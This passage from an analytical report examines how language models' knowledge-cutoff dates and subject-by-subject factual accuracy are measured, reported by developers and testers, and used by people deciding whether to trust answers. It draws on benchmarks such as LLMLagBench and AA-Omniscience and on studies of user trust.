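$$r(m) = \frac{\bar P(m) - \min \bar P}{\max \bar P - \min \bar P}$$

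5. Take the month where $r(m)$ is lowest as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method uses the same articles every month, so the comparison isn't affected by some topics being easier to predict than others. The lowest point is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates. The method gave much the same dates with 100 articles per month as with 5,000, but became unreliable with 50.

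The results depended on how developers had mixed their data. Three early open models, including Pythia, were trained on a collection whose compilers had deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected. The developers of RedPajama, a later open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own website from its web data, which ran to February 2023. The model was still trained on copies of Wikipedia from other sites, which gave it an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

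RedPajama's reported date for Wikipedia was accurate, but the version the model had learned best was nearly four years older, from mid-2019. The model may still have learned some later facts, because the method finds only the version with the most influence on it. The method also measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it answers questions correctly, and it requires access to token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

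### Finding it from questions about the news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) avoid these limits by asking models questions. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand. Each question had to be impossible to answer reliably before the event, which allowed questions about the score of a tennis match but ruled out those about the date of a public holiday. They instructed models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.

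Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The researchers then ordered the scores by date and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. PELT divides the series into stretches with a steady average and applies a penalty for each extra division, so it adds one only where the change is large enough to outweigh the penalty. It can therefore find several partial cutoffs for one model.

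The table gives results for eight models. The last column is the share of questions each model declined to answer after its final drop.

| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gives | Measured drops | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
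| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |

The developer's date was about right for GPT-4o and Grok 4. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, it was ten months later than the measured drop, and for Kimi K2 it was six months later. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. So it still knew about many events in the middle period, but fewer than before. (On an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic gave yet another date for this model, March 2025.)

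At least a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops mark the end of a first stage of training, after which developers added newer material selectively, but it would be surprising if so many companies had ended a stage in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or something may have changed in the web data that all the developers use. The final drops vary much more between models and are easier to trust. Refusals also complicate the scores, because a model that declines a question it could have answered scores the same as one that could not have answered it.

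Users also need the cutoff date less when a model declines questions it can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined nearly every question about events after its final drop, so its users would usually have found out that it couldn't answer. The smallest Gemma 3 model tested, with 4 billion parameters, declined only 13%. These rates come from a prompt that invited models to say when they couldn't answer, which users' ordinary questions don't do.

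### Financial figures and medical guidelines

A model's knowledge of the news may end at a different date from its knowledge of other subjects. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Models chose from four values for each figure and three outcomes for each decision.

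Questions about inflation and interest rates are easy to answer without knowing the fact, because inflation often barely changes from one month to the next and the Federal Reserve leaves rates unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers therefore counted only the figures for which repeating the previous month's value would give a wrong answer, and gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. After these corrections, guessing scores about 27%. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stayed above the midpoint between the guessing score and its 2015–2020 accuracy.

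For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for dates after the middle of 2021, although Meta's stated cutoff was December 2023. In the news test, the same model retained much of its accuracy until September 2023, probably because millions of pages report a major news event, while few repeat the exact closing price of a share in a given month. A question about a precise figure is also harder than one about who won an election. A user who relied on Meta's date would have trusted the model's financial figures for the two and a half years before that date, when they were no more accurate than chance.

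Medical guidelines show a third pattern. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed between successive versions of guidelines from the same medical organisations. The options included the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually with each later year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. For this subject, even a correct cutoff would not clearly separate the answers users can trust from those they should check.

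The models were also poor at matching recommendations to dates. The researchers asked them about guidelines with one old and one new version, checking whether each recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in under 4% of cases. It often seemed to have learned what a guideline recommends without learning when the recommendation took effect.

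### Asking the model

A user who can't find the date may ask the model. Of the eight models in the table, only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B gave the same date as their developers. Grok 4's answer was more than a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's was nearly three years too early.

A model has no record of when it was trained, so it produces a cutoff date the same way it produces any other fact. Developers can train it to give the right date or put the date in the system prompt. Otherwise, it may repeat what other models have said. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave October 2023, the official cutoff of GPT-4o. The models may have learned these dates from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web that mention them.

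A model's answers about recent events can also depend on the cutoff date stated in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official date, it correctly answered 15 November. This may have been a good guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

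Qian and colleagues tested such admissions on a larger scale by asking models to pick a value and state whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Its claims were somewhat informative, since it was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know and 61% when it said it was guessing. These rates imply an AUC of roughly 0.7 for separating right answers from wrong ones. But a user who rejected every answer GPT-5 called a guess would have lost about half of its right answers.

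Other models instead overstated what they knew. Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming to know financial facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, claimed to know 71% of the facts but got 36% right. Small changes in wording also affected how often a model claimed to know something. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a prediction and told it to answer as if on a date before the figure came out, it claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

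### Detecting facts that have changed

Even a model whose confidence usually matched its accuracy would have trouble with outdated facts. Its confidence reflects how strongly the training text supports an answer, and that text stops at the cutoff. If a football coach's name appears hundreds of times in the text, the model will give that name confidently even if the club has since dismissed him.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal inside the model. They used Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left their posts, to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. A fact counted as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. As a model began its answer, the researchers recorded its hidden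 state, the long list of numbers $h$ that it computes internally at each step. They then fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the fact had changed:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. They tested the probe on facts it had not seen. They also used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well from the year in the question alone.

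On six models, the probe separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93. Methods based on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or internal signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. When a post had changed hands after a model's cutoff, the model sometimes named someone who had already left it before the cutoff. In 31% of those cases, the model was more confident than in its typical correct answer.

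The model can't have learned about changes that came after its training. The probe may be picking up signs that a change was likely, such as a post with several recent holders. A formula with no access to the model supports part of this explanation. It uses only how often the post changed hands before the cutoff, $\rho$ times a year, and the number of years since, $\Delta$:

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - e^{-\rho\Delta}$$

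The formula scored 0.71 on the facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The probe scored 0.91 on the same facts, so it used information beyond the formula. The formula alone still did far better than any measure of confidence.

Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that could look up only 20% of its answers. Using the probe to choose which answers to look up caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the best-known measure of uncertainty. The models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests covered only four kinds of fact. Anyone can use the formula, but running the probe requires access to a model's internals, so the developer of a closed model would have to run it and show users the result.

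### When the model searches the web

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The model's cutoff date hardly matters when it finds and uses a current page, but still matters when it answers from memory. Users therefore need to know whether each answer came from a current page or from memory, and they can't tell from the model's name. Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can switch web search off, so the same Claude model may search for one customer and not for another.

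A model with a search tool may not use it when it should. Pęzik and colleagues point out that models may not recognise that a question depends on the date. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, without a search tool, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Its answer relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had made this figure its limit in February 2024. Nothing in such a question suggests that the answer is recent. Some systems search only when the model seems unsure, which works badly for outdated facts because models often state them confidently. In another simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, with 20% of questions sent to search, the probe caught 66% of the errors from outdated facts, while the best rule based on confidence or similar signals caught 34%.

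A search does not always bring the answer up to date. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of tools for searching the medical literature. The effect on accuracy for questions about current guidelines ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 6. In one failure they examined, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting documents, and chose the wrong answer. A user who sees a label such as "searched the web" can infer that the cutoff may not apply, but still has to look at what the search found.

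### What a cutoff date is worth to a user

These studies all tested models, and none measured whether people judge answers better when shown a cutoff date. The disclosure's value to users therefore has to be inferred from the information it provides.

Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions about a subject. The model's stated cutoff is December 2023, but its knowledge of the subject mostly ends in mid-2021. As before, she loses 4 points by acting on a wrong answer and 1 point by checking an answer.

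| Date of the fact | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2021 | 60 | 57 |
| Mid-2021 to December 2023 | 20 | 8 |
| After December 2023 | 20 | 2 |

If she accepts everything, the 33 wrong answers give her a loss of 132. If she checks only what falls after the stated cutoff, she loses 20 to the checks and 60 to the 15 errors that remain, for a total of 80. If she knew the effective cutoff, she would check 40 answers and miss three errors, for a total of 52. In this example, even a misleading date is much better than none, provided it doesn't make her trust the middle group more than she otherwise would.

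To compare a fact with a model's knowledge-cutoff date, users need to know how old the fact is. This is easy when the question includes a date, such as who won an election in 2025. It is harder when they ask who coaches a team or what the safe limit for a chemical is, because the answer may have stayed the same for twenty years or changed last month. For these questions, users also need to know how quickly facts of that kind change.

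### A more useful statement

A developer could publish both pieces of information together, as in the table below for an imaginary model used in December 2026. The dates and rates are invented, and the last column comes from the formula that Elbadry and colleagues used.

| Subject | Knowledge runs to about | Answers change about every | Chance that an answer from memory is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
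| Dates of historical events | no practical limit | almost never | close to 0 |
| Heads of government | March 2026 | 4 years | 17% |
| Football coaches | March 2026 | 18 months | 39% |
| Clinical guidelines | June 2024 | 5 years | 39% |
| Share prices | any date | day | near certain |

The model's information about coaches and guidelines is equally likely to be out of date, because coaches change often and the model's knowledge of guidelines is old. A single cutoff of March 2026 would have hidden the age of its guideline knowledge. The percentages cover only changes since the model's knowledge ended, so the model could still be wrong about facts that have not changed.

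Producing the dates would take a modest amount of work. Cheng and colleagues needed only about 100 documents a month for each source, and each answer in the test by Qian and colleagues was a single letter, so repeating it for a new model takes little compute. For subjects like medicine, where accuracy declines gradually, the developer would have to choose the accuracy level that determines the date, and should publish that level too.

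Few people would consult a table of cutoff dates by subject before asking a question, so the relevant row could appear with the answer: "This model answered from memory, without a web search. Its knowledge of clinical guidelines ends around June 2024. Guidelines like this one change about every five years, so you may want to check for a newer version."

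## How factual accuracy by subject is measured and reported

A cutoff date helps only with facts that may have changed. For other facts, a user would like to know how often the model is right about the subject of her question. Developers and outside testers publish many accuracy figures, but each depends on the questions asked, what counted as a right answer, and how the tester scored answers of "I don't know."

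AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures what a model knows without looking anything up. It is a good test to follow from start to finish because the firm has published its method and keeps adding new models.

### From documents to questions

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains partly because together they account for 44% of American wages. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases do, GPT-5 revised it to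 specify the Privy Council case decided in 2020.

Every question on the test has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and the researchers checked their difficulty by trying them on models from several developers. This filter largely determines how high the scores can be. When the test came out in November 2025, the best accuracy was 39%, reached by both Grok 4 and GPT-5. That figure doesn't measure how accurately these models answer people's everyday questions.

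In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new set of 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower on the new set, although the models had not changed.

### Grading the answers

The model answers each question without documents or web access. The prompt includes the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades the reply. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

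Some of the grading rules are debatable. If the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, the grader marks "1.5" incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment but suggests two names, the grader records an abstention, though a reader may well remember the wrong name.

Let $r$ be the number of right answers, $w$ wrong ones, $q$ partially correct ones and $s$ abstentions, out of $N$ questions. Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures:

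$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r}{N} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{w+q+s} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{r-w}{N}$$

The hallucination rate, as noted earlier, leaves out every question the model got right.

### What each figure tells a user

Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 40 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on 57.

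| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 5% |
| Net score | 40 | 37 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 75% | 93% |

Someone reading an answer already knows that the model didn't abstain, so the last row is closest to what she needs. Without other information about the answer, she should assume a 75% chance that it is correct if it came from Model A and a 93% chance if it came from Model B. Accuracy is more useful before she asks, when she wants to know which model is more likely to have the answer. Only a quarter of Model A's answers are false, but its 50% hallucination rate can easily be misread as meaning that half are.

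The net score puts Model A slightly ahead, which makes sense only at certain stakes. If we ignore partially correct answers, $r = N - w - s$, so

$$r - w = N - (2w + s)$$

The net score therefore rises as $2w + s$ falls, so it treats a wrong answer as exactly twice as bad as an abstention. Suppose a user accepts every answer the model gives and looks up the questions it declines. If acting on a wrong answer counts as a loss of 4 and looking something up as a loss of 1, as before, she loses 100 with Model A and 69 with Model B. Model B is better for her whenever acting on a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as looking up the answer.

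### The results in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the new question set, leads with the net score, accuracy and hallucination rate. It doesn't lead with the share of given answers that are right, but a reader can work it out from accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$, again ignoring partially correct answers:

$$\text{share right} = \frac{A}{A + H(1-A)}$$

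The table combines figures from that page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column and the two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other published numbers using the formula. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how long each model reasons before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Given answers right |
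|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 | 76% |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Argon answered only about half the questions and was nearly always right when it did. Fable 5.1 answered about 90%, and roughly one answer in four was wrong. Users are better off with Argon if they lose more than twice as much from an error as from looking something up, and with Fable 5.1 if they lose less.

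OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This rate is the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The article doesn't give Astra's accuracy, but reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. If Astra's accuracy was about 70%, then about 80% of the answers it gave were right, even though the questions were hard.

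A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% in the first round of tests but got only 16% of the questions right. A program that declined every question would have had a net score of 0 and placed fourth among 36 models.

News reports often get hallucination rates wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". That appears to be Argon's rate, and neither model's rate is a share of all its answers. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon came second to Argon.

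### Splitting the score by subject

An overall score may not help someone with questions about one field. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

The published comparison by domain is seriously limited, however, because Artificial Analysis rescales the net scores within each domain and colours the best model green and the worst red. The model marked green in law could still get many legal questions wrong, and a user can't tell how often it is right or whether to trust its legal answers less than its medical ones.

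Unscaled figures would be more useful, but they would have problems of their own. If a model scored 55% in law and 65% in health, the law questions might simply have been harder. There are also far fewer questions in each subject than in the whole test. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for all 3,000 questions, 4 for an average domain of 500, and 11 for an average topic of 71. The hallucination rate for a topic is even less certain, because it uses only the roughly 28 questions the model failed to answer correctly. If the rate were 50%, its margin of error would be about 19 points. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn readers not to rely on domain or topic scores from the 600 questions they first made public.

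### What developers report

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 used "hallucination rate" in two ways, neither of which matches the definition above. In one test, it meant the share of factual claims that contained an error when models with web access answered prompts like those of ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version had a rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, it meant the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The same version of GPT-5 had a rate of 40% on this test, without web access.

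Model A's hallucination rate is 20% as a share of all questions, 25% as a share of the answers it gives, and 50% as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. All three figures may be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different idea of how far to trust the model from a reader who saw only the last.

Models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA can have very different error rates. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right, and the small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while the GPT-5 model got 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the GPT-5 model.

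Google reported less in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro. It gave a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, but didn't report how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer. It also gave a score for FACTS, a group of factuality tests that combines questions answered from memory with others that require search or a supplied document. Google didn't break down either score by subject. OpenAI's card reported health separately, but those scores measured the quality of whole responses rather than how often medical claims were wrong.

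Later announcements have the same problem. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's internal benchmarks. That is a large improvement, but users can't tell whether to expect one error in six unless they know what kinds of questions the benchmarks included.

### Medicine, law and news

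Tests designed for one field can come closer to what people ask, but they differ so much that their error rates can't be compared with each other.

In medicine, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o, with ten descriptions of patients' symptoms. On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, 56.3% of the time. The researchers also asked 1,298 British adults to work through the same cases, most of them with help from one of the models. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some participants left out important details, and some overlooked correct suggestions. The models are old, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about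 any medical score from tests that don't involve people using the model.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to real use because it consists of 5,000 conversations about health. Graders compare a model's reply with criteria written by doctors, and the score rewards completeness and clear communication as well as accuracy. A reply can therefore lose points without containing a false statement, or keep most of its points despite containing one.

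Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes before they answer, so they should make fewer mistakes than a model without one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) put 202 legal questions to several of these tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. These tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since.

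Artificial Analysis runs a newer test that treats errors more strictly. It uses 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and compares each finished document with the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This suits legal work, where one invented case can ruin a filing, but the score is a success rate for whole documents rather than individual claims.

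The best-known figure for news is 45%, the share of AI assistants' answers that had at least one significant problem in a 2025 European Broadcasting Union study led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Missing or misleading sources were the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. Voronoi, a data graphics site, describes the 45% more narrowly, as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented news content. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a claim about the news.

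### Why a published rate may not apply to a particular user

Most people ask easier questions than the ones in these tests. Suppose Model A also faces 100 easy questions and gets them all right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of its given answers that are right, which is the figure a reader most needs, rises from 75% to 89%. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because correct answers don't enter the calculation. The hallucination rate is therefore less sensitive to easy questions than the other two figures are. The 76% for Claude Fable 5.1 is probably far too low for everyday questions and may be too high for some obscure ones.

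Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time it is asked, and the best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is demanding because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has only about a 90% chance of answering it correctly a hundred times in a row. The score is useful to a company that runs the same query thousands of times, but it understates how often a person who asks once will get a correct answer.

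If questions and answers are on the web, they may end up in a model's training data. This contamination makes scores too high, because the model can repeat answers it would not otherwise know. Jackson and colleagues kept 90% of their questions private for this reason. For the new set, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found them nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the public questions are representative. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because the comparison was made when the new set launched, before developers had had much time to train on its public questions.

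Subjects are also broad. A legal question in AA-Omniscience may be about which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. A model could fail most questions of that kind and still be reliable about the general rules of contract law, which appear in standard textbooks. AA-Omniscience divides its software results further, by programming language, and similar divisions would help in other subjects. Accuracy within medicine also depends on how recently the advice changed, as the tests of clinical guidelines described earlier showed.

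The test's settings may also differ from a user's. The test tells models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which users seldom tell them. It also switches off web search, which many chatbots use, and often runs models at their highest effort setting, which a user of a free chatbot may not get. The original questions were all in English, and many came from American and British sources. These differences don't all shift the rate in the same direction, so a user can't correct for them by adding a few points.

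### Who chooses the figures

A developer that tests its own model can choose which benchmarks to publish, which rivals to compare it with and which results to put first. OpenAI opened its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* with scores for mathematics, abstract puzzles and finding software exploits. Factual reliability was also one of the model's largest improvements. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher.

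*Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Gemini 4 Argon came first outright in 13 of the 19 rows in Google's launch table. Google itself produced Argon's result in ten of the rows. The audit found outside confirmation for one of Google's headline claims, that Argon led an index run by the testing firm Vals AI, but Google had left the closest rival on that index off its chart.

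Developers can also choose which version of a model to report scores for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the variants were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so a company that publishes only the best result will overstate its model's quality. The study concerned people's preferences, but the same selection would inflate an accuracy score.

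The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new companies and stricter indicators. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures disclosure in general, so a high score doesn't mean that a company has published error rates by subject, or that its figures are representative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey of the field, describes "persistent gaps in measurement" across responsible AI.

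Outside testers can fix some of this by giving every model the same questions under the same conditions, keeping the questions secret, and publishing results that a developer would prefer to leave out. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its overall index on tests with private questions or answers, up from less than half, partly to "prevent gaming".

Outside testers also make choices about what to measure. On 4 September 2026, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that independent evaluations had found no major advances in the new model, apart from strong coding and far fewer hallucinations. That same day, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, which it said it had been planning to do for months. By 9 September, the model was tied for first place. Lambert's *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) argues that the field knows much more about how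 to raise scores than about which scores are worth raising.

Testers may also depend on developers for access. The two models with the lowest hallucination rates in October, Argon and Carbon, were then available only to selected users. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon to the public in November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) covered the model's price, speed and coding ability, but the text gave no hallucination rate. The article on GPT-6.2 Astra listed factual knowledge among the model's strengths and gave its 59% hallucination rate only in a chart caption.

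Artificial Analysis could publish the most useful missing figures without running any new tests, because it already grades every answer and knows which topic each question belongs to. These figures are the share of questions each model answered in each domain and the share of those answers that were right, with margins of error.

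## Whether accuracy figures change what users rely on

Publishing a model's accuracy in every subject would help only users who acted differently after seeing the figures. Users already have some idea of how good a model is, mostly from using it. A student who has found a chatbot excellent at correcting her essays may trust it just as much when she asks about a medicine, although skill at correcting essays is weak evidence of medical knowledge. Accuracy figures for each subject could correct this mistake, so their value depends partly on how often people make it.

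### Trust carried from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people the same simulated AI system for correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs in advance so they could set its accuracy in each task. Each participant estimated the AI's accuracy and decided 30 times whether to accept its output or do the work themselves.

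People's beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's tended to begin the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this may be temperament, because people with a greater tendency to trust automation also began with higher beliefs. But if changes due to experience carry over at the same rate, a user whose success with geography questions raises her estimate from 80% to 96% will also begin the drug dose questions with an estimate 5 or 6 points higher, although the model is much worse at them.

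She could correct this by watching how the model does on doses, but people correct such beliefs slowly. Suppose she starts with a belief $m$ in the model's accuracy and gives it as much weight as $k$ answers she has already seen. If she then sees $n$ more answers, of which $s$ are right, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{k\,m + s}{k + n}$$

If she starts at 80%, with a weight of ten answers, and sees the model get four out of ten right, her belief should fall to 60%. Participants moved in the right direction but at about half the Bayesian rate, which would leave her at 70%. Slow updating can be reasonable for someone with years of relevant experience, who should use a large $k$. But years of seeing the model correct grammar should count for little when the question is about doses.

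The experiment also suggests that disclosure could work, because participants' decisions to accept the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. An accuracy figure that changed this belief should therefore change their decisions too.

### What people infer from a single answer

However, people generalise selectively from a model's answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, most of them subjects in the MMLU benchmark. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people's estimates didn't change. To study the exceptions, they trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's estimates and focused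 on those, collecting 18,972 judgments this way.

The two experiments are compatible. People infer little about how an unnamed model will do on an unrelated subject from one answer, but they form a general impression of a system they keep using. Even with repeated use, only about a third of a difference in belief carried over to the next task. Users therefore seem to have something between a single opinion of a model and a separate opinion for each subject.

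When people do generalise, they may do so in ways that suit humans better than machines. For example, we expect someone who can answer college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) summarises Vafa and colleagues' results as showing that people are good at predicting another human's performance across tasks but poor at predicting a language model's.

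This can leave users worse off with a better model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind, and as before loses 4 by acting on a wrong answer and 1 by looking something up. She correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, looks up the other 20 answers, and loses 20. Because the stronger model can do the harder calculus, she accepts all 30 of its answers, ten of which are wrong, and loses 40. With accuracy figures for each subject, she would look up only the single-variable questions and lose 10.

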